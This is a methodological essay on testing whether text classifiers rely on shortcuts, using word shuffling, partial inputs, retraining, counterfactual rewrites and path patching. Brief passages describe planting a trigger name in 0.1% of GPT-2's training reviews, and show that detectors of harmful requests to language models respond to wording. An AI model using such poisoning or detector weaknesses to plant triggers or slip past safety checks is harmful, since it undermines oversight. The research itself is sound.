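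Large language models vary in how strongly they default to one answer. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns from RTE, the share of pairs to which Muse Glimmer 30B gave its most common answer rose from 64% to 99%, while the share for OLMo 3 7B fell from 62% to 60%. On the biomedical yes/no questions, most of the models answered "yes" more often as the evidence passages got worse. Their accuracy stayed at 97 to 100% on questions whose correct answer was "yes", and nearly all the losses were on the others. Testing only the "yes" questions would have suggested that damaging the evidence made no difference.

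The experimenter can estimate the classifier's default label by giving it random words. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) does this to correct language models that favour one label. When GPT-J classified tweets as hateful or not, it was biased towards "hateful". Correcting for the preference it showed on random words from the tweets reduced this bias. Random English words did not work as well, so the words should come from the same kind of text that the classifier is being tested on. For film reviews, the experimenter could mix words from many reviews into texts of normal length and count how often the classifier chooses each label.

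Behaviour on meaningless text is a less reliable guide to behaviour on normal text when the input is a pair of sentences. *Batch Calibration* (2023) found that putting "N/A" in both fields, which should be uninformative, pushed a model towards "entailment", perhaps because the two fields matched.

### Confident answers to nonsense

A classifier can also keep its label on nonsense for reasons that have little to do with the original text. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, deleted words from an input one at a time for as long as the prediction stayed the same. At each step they removed one of the least important words. The importance of a word *x*ᵢ is the fall in the probability of the predicted label *y* when that word is missing:

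*g*(*x*ᵢ) = *f*(*y* | *x*) − *f*(*y* | *x* without *x*ᵢ)

"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" shortened the second sentence of each SNLI pair to an average of 1.5 words, and the questions in a reading comprehension task to an average of 2.3. When "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", the model still chose the correct answer from the passage, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

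People could not do the same. Their score on the reading questions fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on SNLI's entailment pairs fell from 76% to 28%. They still recognized 61% of the contradictions, so some of the remaining words were informative.

The leftover words may not be the keywords behind the original prediction. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a man and a woman dancing in the street, and the second is "Two man is dancing on the street". The model predicted a contradiction, and still did when only "dancing" remained. That word agrees with the first sentence, so it is hard to see how it could be the reason for a contradiction. The search also makes such results more likely, because it tries many deletions and keeps only those that preserve the label.

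Another of their examples is more damaging to premise 4. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, deleting one other word moved "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. If removing one word can change another word's influence this much, shuffling all of them could too.

Feng and colleagues then trained the models further to be uncertain about shortened texts. Accuracy on normal SNLI pairs stayed at 85.7%, while the average length of the leftover text rose from 1.5 to 2.2 words. On the reading questions, the average length rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, also with no loss of accuracy. Behaviour on nonsense can therefore change a good deal while accuracy on normal text stays the same. These models predate BERT, but Gupta and colleagues found much the same when they taught RoBERTa to reject damaged text.

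### Removing features and retraining

Researchers who study images have faced the same problem for years. To check whether a method has found the important pixels, they remove the pixels it picked and measure how much accuracy falls. But a picture with missing pixels is unlike the training data, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. The researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify the images, and about 63 of the 76 points lost can be explained by the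 original network's unfamiliarity with such images.

They also tested this on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when they removed the 12 useless features first, but with retraining it fell only after all 12 were gone.

Retraining also has a problem, because it produces a different network from the one under study. Hooker and colleagues concede this but argue that if a retrained network does worse without certain features, the original probably used them. If accuracy doesn't fall, it is harder to infer that the original didn't use them, because the new network may have switched to other features that contain the same information. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that retraining reveals more about the data set than about a particular model. The altered data can also contain new cues, and *Full-Gradient Representation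 for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) gives the positions of the missing pixels as an example.

Suppose a classifier relies on Cage's name in normal reviews and ignores "dull" and "drags". A new classifier trained on shuffled reviews might learn to use all three words, or only the two negative ones. Its accuracy would show that shuffled reviews contain enough evidence for the label, but not which words the first classifier had used.

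Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that when an experimenter alters the input to a single trained model and the output changes, the alteration caused the change. They object that the output on unfamiliar input depends partly on things the model did not learn from data, such as the random numbers it started training with. In their example, a BERT model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an experimenter then replaces each word with a special mask token. The model never saw the mask while learning this task, so its output depends on its starting point and settings, and so does any importance score that uses that output.

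A simple check on the shuffling test is to train several classifiers on the same normal reviews with different random seeds, then give them all the same shuffled texts. If they agree on nearly all the normal reviews but often disagree on the shuffled versions, their responses to shuffled text depend partly on the random seed.

Hase and colleagues instead propose including damaged texts in the model's training from the start. For each training text, they added a copy with most of its words removed and the original label attached. Accuracy on normal text fell by only 0.7 points on average across six data sets, and accuracy on damaged text rose by up to 22.9 points. People can use this model in practice, unlike one retrained only for the evaluation.

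Training on damaged texts also changed which words seemed to be enough for a prediction. Hase and colleagues searched each SNLI text for a small set of words that would keep the model confident in its original label. For normally trained BERT models, the best search method found sets that left them 1.7 points more confident than the full text did. For models trained on damaged texts, the best sets left them 14.2 points less confident. Some of the apparent power of those few words therefore came from the normally trained models' unfamiliarity with such short inputs. The other data sets did not show such a large difference.

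Training on shuffled reviews with their original labels can distort a shortcut test, because it rewards the classifier for labelling scrambled text by its keywords. A high same-prediction rate would then partly result from the training. Taware and colleagues' extra class for scrambled text has the opposite effect, because it trains the classifier to give such text its own label.

### When a classifier could cheat but doesn't

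Tests on sentence pairs have led to a similar dispute. In a partial-input test, researchers train a classifier on only part of each input, such as the second sentence of each SNLI pair. Nobody can tell whether one sentence follows from another without reading both, so a score well above chance means that the visible sentence contains some cue to the label. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such methods, groups word shuffling with these tests because it also withholds part of the information. The survey adds that researchers cannot tell from a high score what the cue is.

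A low score is no proof that a data set is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by adding one code word to each sentence of a pair. Each combination of code words had a fixed label:

| Code word in first sentence | B in second sentence | D in second sentence | F in second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
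| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every code word occurs with all three labels, so it is useless by itself. A classifier must see both sentences to use the code words, but it can then label every pair correctly from them.

In the paper's example from real data, a BERT classifier got 70.1% of SNLI pairs right from the second sentence alone and 88.3% from both sentences. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence to the second raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to about 15% of the pairs it had got wrong. For example, it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction when the extra noun was "camera". The guess was reasonable because children near a camera were usually smiling in similar training pairs, but one noun can't establish a contradiction.

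Shuffling has the same blind spot for shortcuts that depend on word order, such as the planted pair of nonsense tokens.

A high score on scrambled text is just as easy to misread. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, imagine a person who learns a task from examples that allow cheating. If the teacher hides part of each example, the learner has to cheat to succeed, but may still do the task properly when given the full examples.

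They tested this on RoBERTa models trained on complete inputs. They took SNLI pairs that a simpler classifier had labelled correctly, either from the second sentence alone or from short word sequences in both sentences. One of them rewrote the first sentence by hand so that the correct label changed. In one pair, the second sentence was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original first sentence placed the girl in a green field, which made the pair a contradiction. The rewrite moved her to the Sahara, which changed the correct label to "entailment".

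A model that ignored the first sentence would have kept its old answer and been wrong. RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs right, averaged over the six possible changes of label. It did similarly well (about 75%) on 300 examples from a related task, which asks whether an extra sentence makes a claim more or less likely. A classifier based on short word sequences scored 16% on the SNLI pairs and 24% on the related task.

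The models had therefore learned to use the first sentence, even though a classifier could get 70% of ordinary SNLI pairs right without it. But the "they don't" in the paper's title is too strong. RoBERTa scored only 42% on pairs whose label changed from "neutral" to "entailment", and Srikanth and Rudinger say that cues sometimes overrode the context. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that models trained on complete inputs sometimes rely on one part, depending on the task and data.

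If a classifier gives a scrambled review its original label, the words in that order were enough for the label. They may not have decided the label of the normal review, where the classifier could also use the meaning. For example, a review may express the same criticism through the words "dreadful" and "tedious" and through a sentence that explains what went wrong. Either could be enough for the label, and shuffling can't show which one the classifier used when it had both, because it leaves only the words. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies models that judge where an AI agent made its mistake, draws the same distinction. It tests whether a judge follows a cue by moving the cue and leaving the mistake where it was.

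### Three places to shuffle

An experimenter can shuffle the test texts, the training texts or both. The resulting accuracies may look alike, but they answer different questions:

| Training texts | Test texts | What the accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Shuffled | How well this particular classifier labels scrambled text |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | How much a classifier of this type can learn about the labels from words without their order |
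| Shuffled | Normal | Whether what it learned from scrambled text is enough for normal text |

Shuffling only the test set examines the classifier that people will use, but gives it unfamiliar input. Shuffling the training set as well largely removes this problem but produces a new classifier, so the result mainly describes the data set. In partial-input tests, researchers likewise train a new classifier on the shortened inputs, so the results don't establish how a classifier trained on complete inputs behaves.

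Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared all three designs, though they removed nouns instead of shuffling words. The figures are accuracies averaged over three training runs:

| Classifier and task | Nothing removed | Test only | Training and test | Training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 87.8% | 72.8% | 77.7% | 85.8% |
| BERT, MNLI | 83.9% | 70.2% | 73.3% | 81.3% |
| RoBERTa, RTE | 70.8% | 54.0% | 56.7% | 62.9% |

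Removing nouns from only the test pairs lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI by 15 points. Removing them from the training pairs too recovered about five of those points, so roughly a third of the loss came from unfamiliar input and the rest from missing information. Unfamiliarity accounted for a much larger share of the loss in Hooker and colleagues' experiments with photographs. The share could be different again for shuffled text. Measuring it would take two classifiers, one trained on normal reviews and one on shuffled reviews, both tested on the same shuffled reviews. If the second is much more accurate, the first classifier's errors came mostly from unfamiliar input.

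Changing only the training texts lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI by just two points. The drop was just as small when Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on shuffled film reviews. This doesn't show that their classifier ignores word order in normal test reviews, because RoBERTa had already learned from a great deal of normal text in pretraining. It also doesn't show what a classifier trained on normal text relies on, since the two classifiers may reach similar accuracy in different ways.

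Retrained models can also fail in ways that an average score doesn't show. In an earlier study, a RoBERTa model trained on RTE without nouns scored 47.3% on normal pairs. Exactly that share of the pairs is labelled "entailment", so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suspect that the model gave every pair the same answer. Their three new runs averaged 62.9%. An experimenter should therefore repeat the training and count how often the model predicts each label.

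Large language models are expensive to retrain, and putting examples in the prompt doesn't seem to be a substitute. OLMo 3 32B kept 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI with the nouns removed, whether the five examples in the prompt were normal or also had their nouns removed.

### When scrambling is itself a cue

A classifier can learn to treat scrambled word order as evidence for a label. If an experimenter shuffled only the negative reviews and trained a classifier on the data, the classifier could identify those reviews by words such as "dreadful" or by their scrambled order. The experimenter couldn't tell from its accuracy which it had used, because the negative words and the scrambled order would always occur together, a problem statisticians call confounding.

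Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, removed the confounding by assigning labels at random:

1. Give each text the label 0 or 1 by the equivalent of a coin toss, whatever it says.
2. Shuffle the words of each training text labelled 1 with probability *p*, and leave all texts labelled 0 alone.
3. Train a classifier on these texts.
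4. Take new texts with the random label 1 and measure the classifier's accuracy on them twice, once shuffled and once in normal order.

The second accuracy subtracted from the first gives what they call learnability:

*P*(label 1 | shuffled) − *P*(label 1 | normal order)

Since the labels are random, the classifier can tell the two groups apart only by the shuffling, not by topic or opinion. Learnability is 1 if the classifier gives label 1 to every shuffled text and to no normal one, and 0 if shuffling makes no difference.

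They tested BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and an older network, TextRNN, on eight kinds of altered text, including typing errors and shuffled words. All four models learned to detect the change when every text labelled 1 was altered, but they differed when alterations were rare. For shuffled film reviews, BERT scored 1.77 and TextRNN 0.59 on a summary score that gives extra weight to results with rare alterations and can exceed 1. BERT therefore needs far fewer examples to learn that scrambled order predicts a label.

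Zhang and colleagues also trained the models normally and tested them on altered text. The more easily a model could learn to detect an alteration, the more accuracy it tended to lose. The rank correlations between learnability and the change in accuracy ranged from −0.64 to −0.82 on three data sets. One explanation is that models treat text differently when they detect that it is damaged, which would count against premise 4. But a model that is more sensitive to word order would also detect shuffling more easily and lose more accuracy from it, even if it treated every keyword the same way in normal and shuffled text. The correlation is consistent with both explanations, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown that the relationship is causal.

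In real training data, disordered text may be correlated with a label. Suppose that much of the spam used to train a filter consists of lists of unconnected words, such as "pills watches cheap now free best", while nearly all legitimate messages are written in sentences. The filter may learn that disordered text is spam. It would then give shuffled spam the same label almost every time, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it relies on keywords such as "pills". The filter would also label most shuffled legitimate messages as spam, although they contain no such words. The same could happen with a classifier of low-quality posts, where garbled wording is a good reason for the label.

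Zhang and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem. One of their alterations doubled the punctuation marks, but Yelp reviewers already write things like "The burgers are awesome!!" The results for that alteration differed so much from the others that they left it out of their Yelp analysis.

An experimenter can check whether the filter uses disorder as a cue for spam by reporting the same-prediction rate separately for spam and legitimate messages. If the rate is high for spam and low for legitimate messages, disorder may be pushing the filter towards "spam". Graded shuffling can provide further evidence. If this is happening, the probability of "spam" should rise as legitimate messages become more disordered, even if they contain no suspicious words.

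A default label could produce the same pattern, so the experimenter also needs to check the training data. They can use a language model to find messages with very improbable word order and count how many are spam. If most are, they can train a second filter without those messages, repeat the training with several seeds, and give both filters the same shuffled legitimate messages. If the second filter labels far fewer of them "spam", the first had probably learned to treat scrambled word order as a sign of spam.

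## Which other tests are needed to identify a shortcut?

Shuffling leaves the suspected keyword in the text, so to test whether a classifier relies on Cage's name, researchers have to change the name and keep the rest of the review. They can do this in several ways, and each has its own problems.

### Removing the cue and keeping the label

The most complete procedure is UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava applied to the MNLI sentence pairs. It covers everything from the search for possible shortcuts to the final test on a classifier:

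1. The language model GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a rule, a line of code that returns true or false for any example.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule matches its description. Software merges rules that are nearly the same.
3. A statistical test looks for rules that go with a label at an odds ratio of at least 1.5. Rules that pass on 70% of the sample must pass again on the other 30%.
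4. The classifier labels examples that match a rule but have a different correct label. If it predicts the rule's label unusually often there, the rule stays in.
5. GPT-4o rewrites matching examples so that the rule no longer applies but the correct label stays the same. Code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the rewritten example without seeing the intended answer.
6. The classifier reads both versions. The change is Δ*p* = *p*(rewritten) − *p*(original), where *p* is the probability of the label that goes with the rule.

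The procedure confirms a rule if this probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

The repeat in step 3 matters because there are so many rules. GPT-4o generated 625 patterns from 5,000 examples, and 172 distinct, working rules remained. With three labels, that makes 516 comparisons, so about 26 would pass a 5% test by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava also apply a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Writing the patterns as code helps because code gives the same answer every time. When they used language models to check whether a pattern was present, the best model's answers matched the code's 93.9% of the time.

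They kept the ten highest-scoring rules. The changes in the table appear to be BERT's, averaged over three training runs.

| Rule | Label | Odds ratio | Examples tested | Change (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
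| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Words such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
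| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

Only the negation rule simply checks one sentence for keywords from a list. The list has 21 words, including "never", so the odds ratio of 2.86 that the paper's introduction gives for "never" applies to the whole list.

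All ten rules passed step 4 for both models, but the rewrites confirmed only six for RoBERTa. A classifier can therefore make suspicious errors on examples that contain a pattern even if the pattern isn't the cause, perhaps because those examples share something else. This is a good reason to test the suspected cue by changing it, as well as examining the errors.

### How far can the rewrites be trusted?

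The last row of the table shows only that the test didn't confirm reliance on this rule. Ravuru and Srivastava go further, concluding that neither model exploits it, and they cite it to show that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee reliance. But the probability fell by 7.4 points, more than for two of the rules they confirmed, and the test had too few examples to detect such an effect reliably. With 27 examples, it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size at the usual 5% threshold, and only about 15% at the 1% threshold they used. An 80% chance would have required roughly 120 examples.

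RoBERTa's other three failures are more convincing, because its average changes were under three points in every training run.

The rewrites may also have changed some correct labels. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI rewrites and found that five had shifted in meaning, for example by softening "never" to "rarely", though all five were borderline. If one rewrite in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the classifier rightly lowered the probability of contradiction by 50 points on those, the average would fall by five points even if the classifier used no shortcut. That is most of the effect for the weakest confirmed rules. RoBERTa's results count against this explanation, because it was tested on the same rewrites as BERT and its probabilities should also have fallen if the labels had changed.

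All three training runs of each model used the same set of rewrites. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on the random seed, but a new set of rewrites might still give a different result.

One published rewrite shows two further problems. The original second sentence denies that Hindu or Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed "neither" to "cannot" and "no one knows" to "unknown", and removed "all" from the first sentence. These changes removed four of the ten patterns at once, which is why each measured effect is only an upper bound. But "cannot" and "unknown" are also negative words, though they aren't on the list. If BERT responds to negative wording in general, the rewrite removed only part of the cue, and the measured effect could be too small.

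The experiment also lacks a comparison with rewrites that keep the pattern. GPT-4o's phrasing might change the classifier's probabilities regardless of what it removes. Having GPT-4o rephrase the pair but keep "never" would measure that effect, which the experimenter could then subtract.

For the 13 sentiment rules, which UNMASK rejected, the average changes were 0.26 and 0.67 points in the two collections. Ravuru and Srivastava present this result as a check that the procedure finds no shortcuts where none exist. The check is weak because it used one training run of one model and rewrites that had to preserve the opinion.

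Retraining BERT to rely less on the nine confirmed rules provided a better check. The test used HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words whether or not the second sentence follows from the first. On one group of misleading pairs, accuracy rose from 9.5% to 55.5%. Results varied widely across the three runs, but the gain fits the finding that BERT had relied on shared words.

### Swapping a name and following its effect

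A name is easier to change than a grammatical pattern because the rest of the sentence can stay the same. Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in film reviews and compared the name tied to negative reviews with random names of the same gender and number of tokens. In one of their models, using the planted name instead of a random one lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 83.1% to 63.5% and raised accuracy on negative reviews from 72.2% to 88.8%.

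The random names control for the effect of swapping itself. Without them, a sceptic could argue that any unfamiliar name would have affected the classifier.

They then traced the name's effect inside GPT-2 with a method called path patching:

1. Run the model on a review with the planted name.
2. Run it on the same review with a random name, and store the internal numbers.
3. Run it on the first version again, but overwrite the output of one component with its stored value.

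If the last run gives a different prediction from the first, that component carries part of the name's effect. A few attention heads in the last layers had the largest direct effect, and one head contributed most. These heads attended more to the planted name than to random names, and their output pushed the model towards a label. They depended mainly on the first layer's processing of the name.

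To check this account, the researchers took reviews with a random name and inserted the planted name's values along that path only. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the planted name was actually in the text. The path therefore accounts for just over half of the effect on positive reviews, and for 11.4 of the 16.6 points on negative reviews.

Switching the heads off had the opposite effect. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 81.4% on positive reviews containing the name tied to criticism, and from 31.6% to 61.8% on negative reviews containing the name tied to praise. On reviews with the original names, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Together these results are persuasive, because general damage to the model would have affected the reviews with the original names too.

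Eshuijs and colleagues didn't shuffle any texts, but their method could test premise 4 directly. An experimenter could trace the same name in ordered and shuffled reviews. If the same heads carried the name's effect about equally strongly in both, the experimenter could reasonably conclude that the classifier treats the name the same way in both. The method requires access to the model's internal numbers and has so far been tried on only one small model and one kind of shortcut.

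Their results also indicate how weak a real shortcut can be. They planted a name in 0.1% of the training reviews, about 25, and tied only 80% of those to the expected label. Accuracy on reviews with a misleading name still fell by four points. A test that detects only perfect, frequent cues would miss this shortcut.

### Changing the meaning and keeping the shortcut

The reverse intervention changes a text just enough to flip its correct label. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise film reviews so that negative ones became positive and positive ones became negative. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Some edits replaced adjectives, some added sarcasm, and some changed a rating from 3 stars to 8.

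Deleting the two negations from the Cage review leaves "Cage is dull here and the plot drags", which reverses the opinion but keeps the name and the words "dull" and "drags". A classifier that labels both versions negative has missed the negations. It might be relying on the name or on "dull" and "drags", and comparing the two versions doesn't show which.

Kaushik and colleagues trained an LSTM on original reviews. It labelled 79.3% of original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of revised ones, which is not much better than guessing. BERT did better. Training the LSTM on both original and revised reviews raised its accuracy to 81.7% and 92.0%, presumably because each film's genre, cast and plot now appeared with both labels and no longer predicted either.

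This test has an advantage over shuffling because the altered text is readable and has a correct label. But people don't agree on what the smallest change is. When two workers revised the same review, both edited only about a quarter of the positions that either had edited, and for the longest reviews this fell to 16%. The workers may also have introduced habits of their own. An LSTM trained only on revised reviews scored 89.1% on other revised reviews and 62.5% on originals, so some of what it learned didn't carry over. It would help to collect several revisions of each review and report how much the results differ between them.

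### Showing the classifier only part of the text

Another approach hides words and treats the classifier's answer to what remains as a measure of bias. Qian, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Inference for Text Classification Debiasing*, give a trained classifier three inputs:

- The full text *x*.
- A version *x*₀ with every word masked, to measure the classifier's preference for a label when it sees nothing. In practice they use the average of the training texts' internal representations.
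- A version *x*₁ with the main content words masked and the other words left visible, to measure what they call keyword bias.

They then correct the prediction by subtraction:

*c*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) − *a* *f*(*x*₀) − *b* *f*(*x*₁)

Here *f* is the classifier's output, either probabilities or the raw scores used to compute them. The weights *a* and *b* are the values, found by search, that give the best results on a validation set.

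On eleven data sets, the correction raised RoBERTa's average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) from 68.6% to 69.8%, though it lowered RoBERTa's score on two of them. It raised an older network's average from 30.1% to 35.3%. It seems modestly useful as a correction but is much less useful as a test for shortcuts, because *a* and *b* can take any value from −2 to 2, including values that add the supposed bias back in. The search selects values that improve the score, and these may have little to do with the size of any shortcut.

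The choice of words to mask is also a problem. Qian and colleagues use software that picks out the words most central to a text, about 62% of them, to mask and leaves the rest, such as "the" and "very". In the Cage review, such software could easily pick out "Cage". The masked version would then no longer contain the shortcut, so the subtraction couldn't remove it.

A keyword-only input avoids this by masking everything except the suspected word, so the classifier would see "Cage" and nine masks. But the subtraction still assumes that the name contributes as much in the full review as it does alone. In the earlier example, the probability of "negative" was 0.80 with "Cage" and 0.55 with "Marlow". Suppose that a fully masked review gives 0.50 and "Cage" alone gives 0.75. In log-odds, the name adds 1.10, and subtracting that from the full review's 1.39 leaves 0.29, a probability of 0.57. This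 is close to the 0.55 that the classifier gives when the name is replaced. But if "Cage" alone gives 0.95, the same calculation leaves a probability of 0.17. It would greatly overestimate the name's effect in a real sentence, because the classifier had no other words to use when it saw the name alone.

Keyword-only inputs, with all words but the keyword masked, are at least as strange as scrambled sentences, so the objection to premise 4 applies to them too. But they do show whether the name alone can be enough for a label.

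### When do the effects add?

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, work out conditions under which a shortcut adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Their method makes a copy of each text for every value of the shortcut, such as each actor's name, and averages the model's predictions across the copies. Because every text is given all the values, the one it started with does not affect the average. The editing needs no retraining or correct labels.

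For a shortcut value *s* and two labels, their result is

log-odds(edited text) = log-odds(content alone) + λ(*s*)

λ(*s*) = log[*P*(*s* | label 1) / *P*(*s* | label 0)]

The probabilities in λ(*s*) come from the training data. If 3% of negative training reviews mention Cage and 1% of positive ones do, then his name adds log 3, or 1.10, to the log-odds of "negative" in every review that mentions him.

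The result assumes that the classifier's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data and that, among reviews with the same label, the name is unrelated to the rest of the content. Either assumption may be false. For example, if negative reviews of Cage's films complain about his acting while other negative reviews complain about the script, the second assumption is false, and the name's effect can vary from one review to another. The edited texts must also resemble the training texts. Shuffled reviews do not, so the equation gives no reason to expect the same λ(*s*) in them.

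An experimenter can still use the equation as a benchmark. The difference in log-odds between the "Cage" and "Marlow" versions of a review estimates the strength of the shortcut in that review, without requiring a label. If the difference is about the same in all normal reviews but smaller in shuffled ones, shuffling probably reduced it.

Matton and colleagues tested their method on six open-weight language models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the shortcut was an added remark such as "I think this solution is correct". They trained the models on data in which one of the remarks strongly predicted the answer, then tested them on data with the link reversed.

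The reported metric, AUROC, is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. On the maths task, the unedited models scored 0.062, and averaging over equally weighted edits raised this to 0.700. Even models without the special training scored only 0.113, so they already tended to agree with the user's remark. On a second task, with gender as the shortcut for occupation, the same averaging raised AUROC from 0.271 to 0.913.

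### Detectors of harmful text

Shortcuts matter more in classifiers that detect abusive or dangerous text than in those that classify film reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. It found ten patterns, and rewriting the comments to remove these patterns lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 points, much more than any change on MNLI.

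The probability fell most, by 66.8 points, with insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are fair evidence of toxicity. But it also fell by 43.0 points with religious words and by 52.1 points with the names of ethnic, religious or racial groups. If the word "Muslim" makes the detector more likely to label a harmless comment toxic, it can silence people for describing themselves.

These figures again come from rewrites that removed several patterns together, so an insult may have disappeared along with the name of the group. Removing one pattern at a time and keeping the others gives better evidence. When the researchers did this for BERT, nine of the ten patterns still had a statistically significant effect. Exclamations such as interjections did not (p = 0.068), although their effect in the joint rewrites was 24.3 points.

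Detectors of harmful requests to language models rely on wording too. In published tests, simple classifiers based on n-grams have performed as well as probes that read a language model's internal numbers. This doesn't prove that the probes use only wording, because a classifier may not use a cue even when that cue is enough to predict the label. In more direct tests, detectors flagged 40 to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a request about a frozen program.

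One abstract from 2026 reports an AUROC below 0.10 after the removal of keywords. A detector that had lost all its information along with the keywords would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the detector ranks the harmful text above the harmless text in fewer than one pair in ten, so reversing its scores would give an AUROC above 0.90. The maths graders' score of 0.062 is also far below 0.5, in their case because the user's remark reliably pointed in the wrong direction.

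Removing keywords could reverse a detector's ranking of harmful and harmless requests in at least two ways. If the experimenter edits only the harmful requests, the harmless ones keep their alarming words and may now score as more harmful. Or the edit may add a signal, such as vague or stilted wording that the detector associates with harmless text. In either case the result shows that the detector responds to wording, but it doesn't measure how well the detector can distinguish the two classes without the keywords. To measure that, the experimenter should edit both classes in the same way, removing the same words wherever they occur and an equal number of neutral words from texts that lack them.

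### A design for the Cage review

A sound test of Cage's name combines the earlier two-by-two comparison with versions of the review that check the editing itself:

| Version | Text given to the classifier |
|---|---|
| Original | Cage is not dull here and the plot never drags |
| Name replaced | Marlow is not dull here and the plot never drags |
| Shuffled | drags the not Cage never plot here dull is and |
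| Shuffled, name replaced | drags the not Marlow never plot here dull is and |
| Name removed | is not dull here and the plot never drags |
| Matched word removed | Cage is not dull here and the never drags |
| Sham edit | Cage is not dull here and the plot never drags |

The sham edit uses the same software as the shuffled version to split the text into words and rejoin them, but keeps the original order. For this review, the output should be identical to the input, and the prediction should not change. In a review with "won't" or "7/10", the software might leave extra spaces or lose a capital letter. Any change in the prediction would then come from the software, not the word order.

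Removing a word damages the grammar, so the experimenter also removes a matched word as a control. "Plot" is a good match for "Cage" because it is also a short noun and the subject of its clause, so removing it does similar damage. The control word must also be about equally common in positive and negative training reviews. If removing "Cage" changes the probability by 25 points and removing "plot" changes it by 3, the damage to the grammar can't explain much of the difference. Replacement needs a control too. In other reviews, the experimenter can substitute "Marlow" for the name of an actor who has no link to either label, and the prediction should hardly change.

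None of this shows that the design could detect a shortcut if there were one, so it also needs a positive control. The experimenter trains a second classifier on the same reviews, but adds another invented name, "Dorrin", to a few negative ones. Replacing "Dorrin" with "Marlow" should lower this classifier's probability of "negative" and leave the first classifier's unchanged. It's worth repeating this with "Dorrin" in different proportions of the reviews, down to the 0.1% at which Eshuijs and colleagues still found an effect. A negative result can't rule out shortcuts weaker than the weakest one the design detects.

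The experimenter should run these tests on at least a few hundred reviews that mention Cage, with several shuffles of each and several training runs, and should decide before looking at the results how small an effect must be to count as none. Three percentage points, the threshold in UNMASK, is a reasonable choice. An effect counts as absent only if its whole confidence interval lies within that margin of zero. An interval from −1 to 12 points is inconclusive, and treating it as evidence of no effect is the mistake to avoid after the tenth MNLI rule.

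The next table lists the controls first because the other rows are hard to interpret if a control fails. "Effect" is the average change in probability when "Marlow" replaces "Cage".

| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The sham edit changes predictions | The software alters the texts. Repair it before interpreting anything else. |
| The design misses the planted name | A missing effect for "Cage" shows nothing. |
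| The matched control changes predictions as much as the edit to "Cage" does | The effect comes from editing, and there is no evidence about the name. |
| Controls pass, labels survive shuffling, no effect in either order | The classifier rarely needs word order for these labels, and it doesn't rely on the name beyond the chosen margin. |
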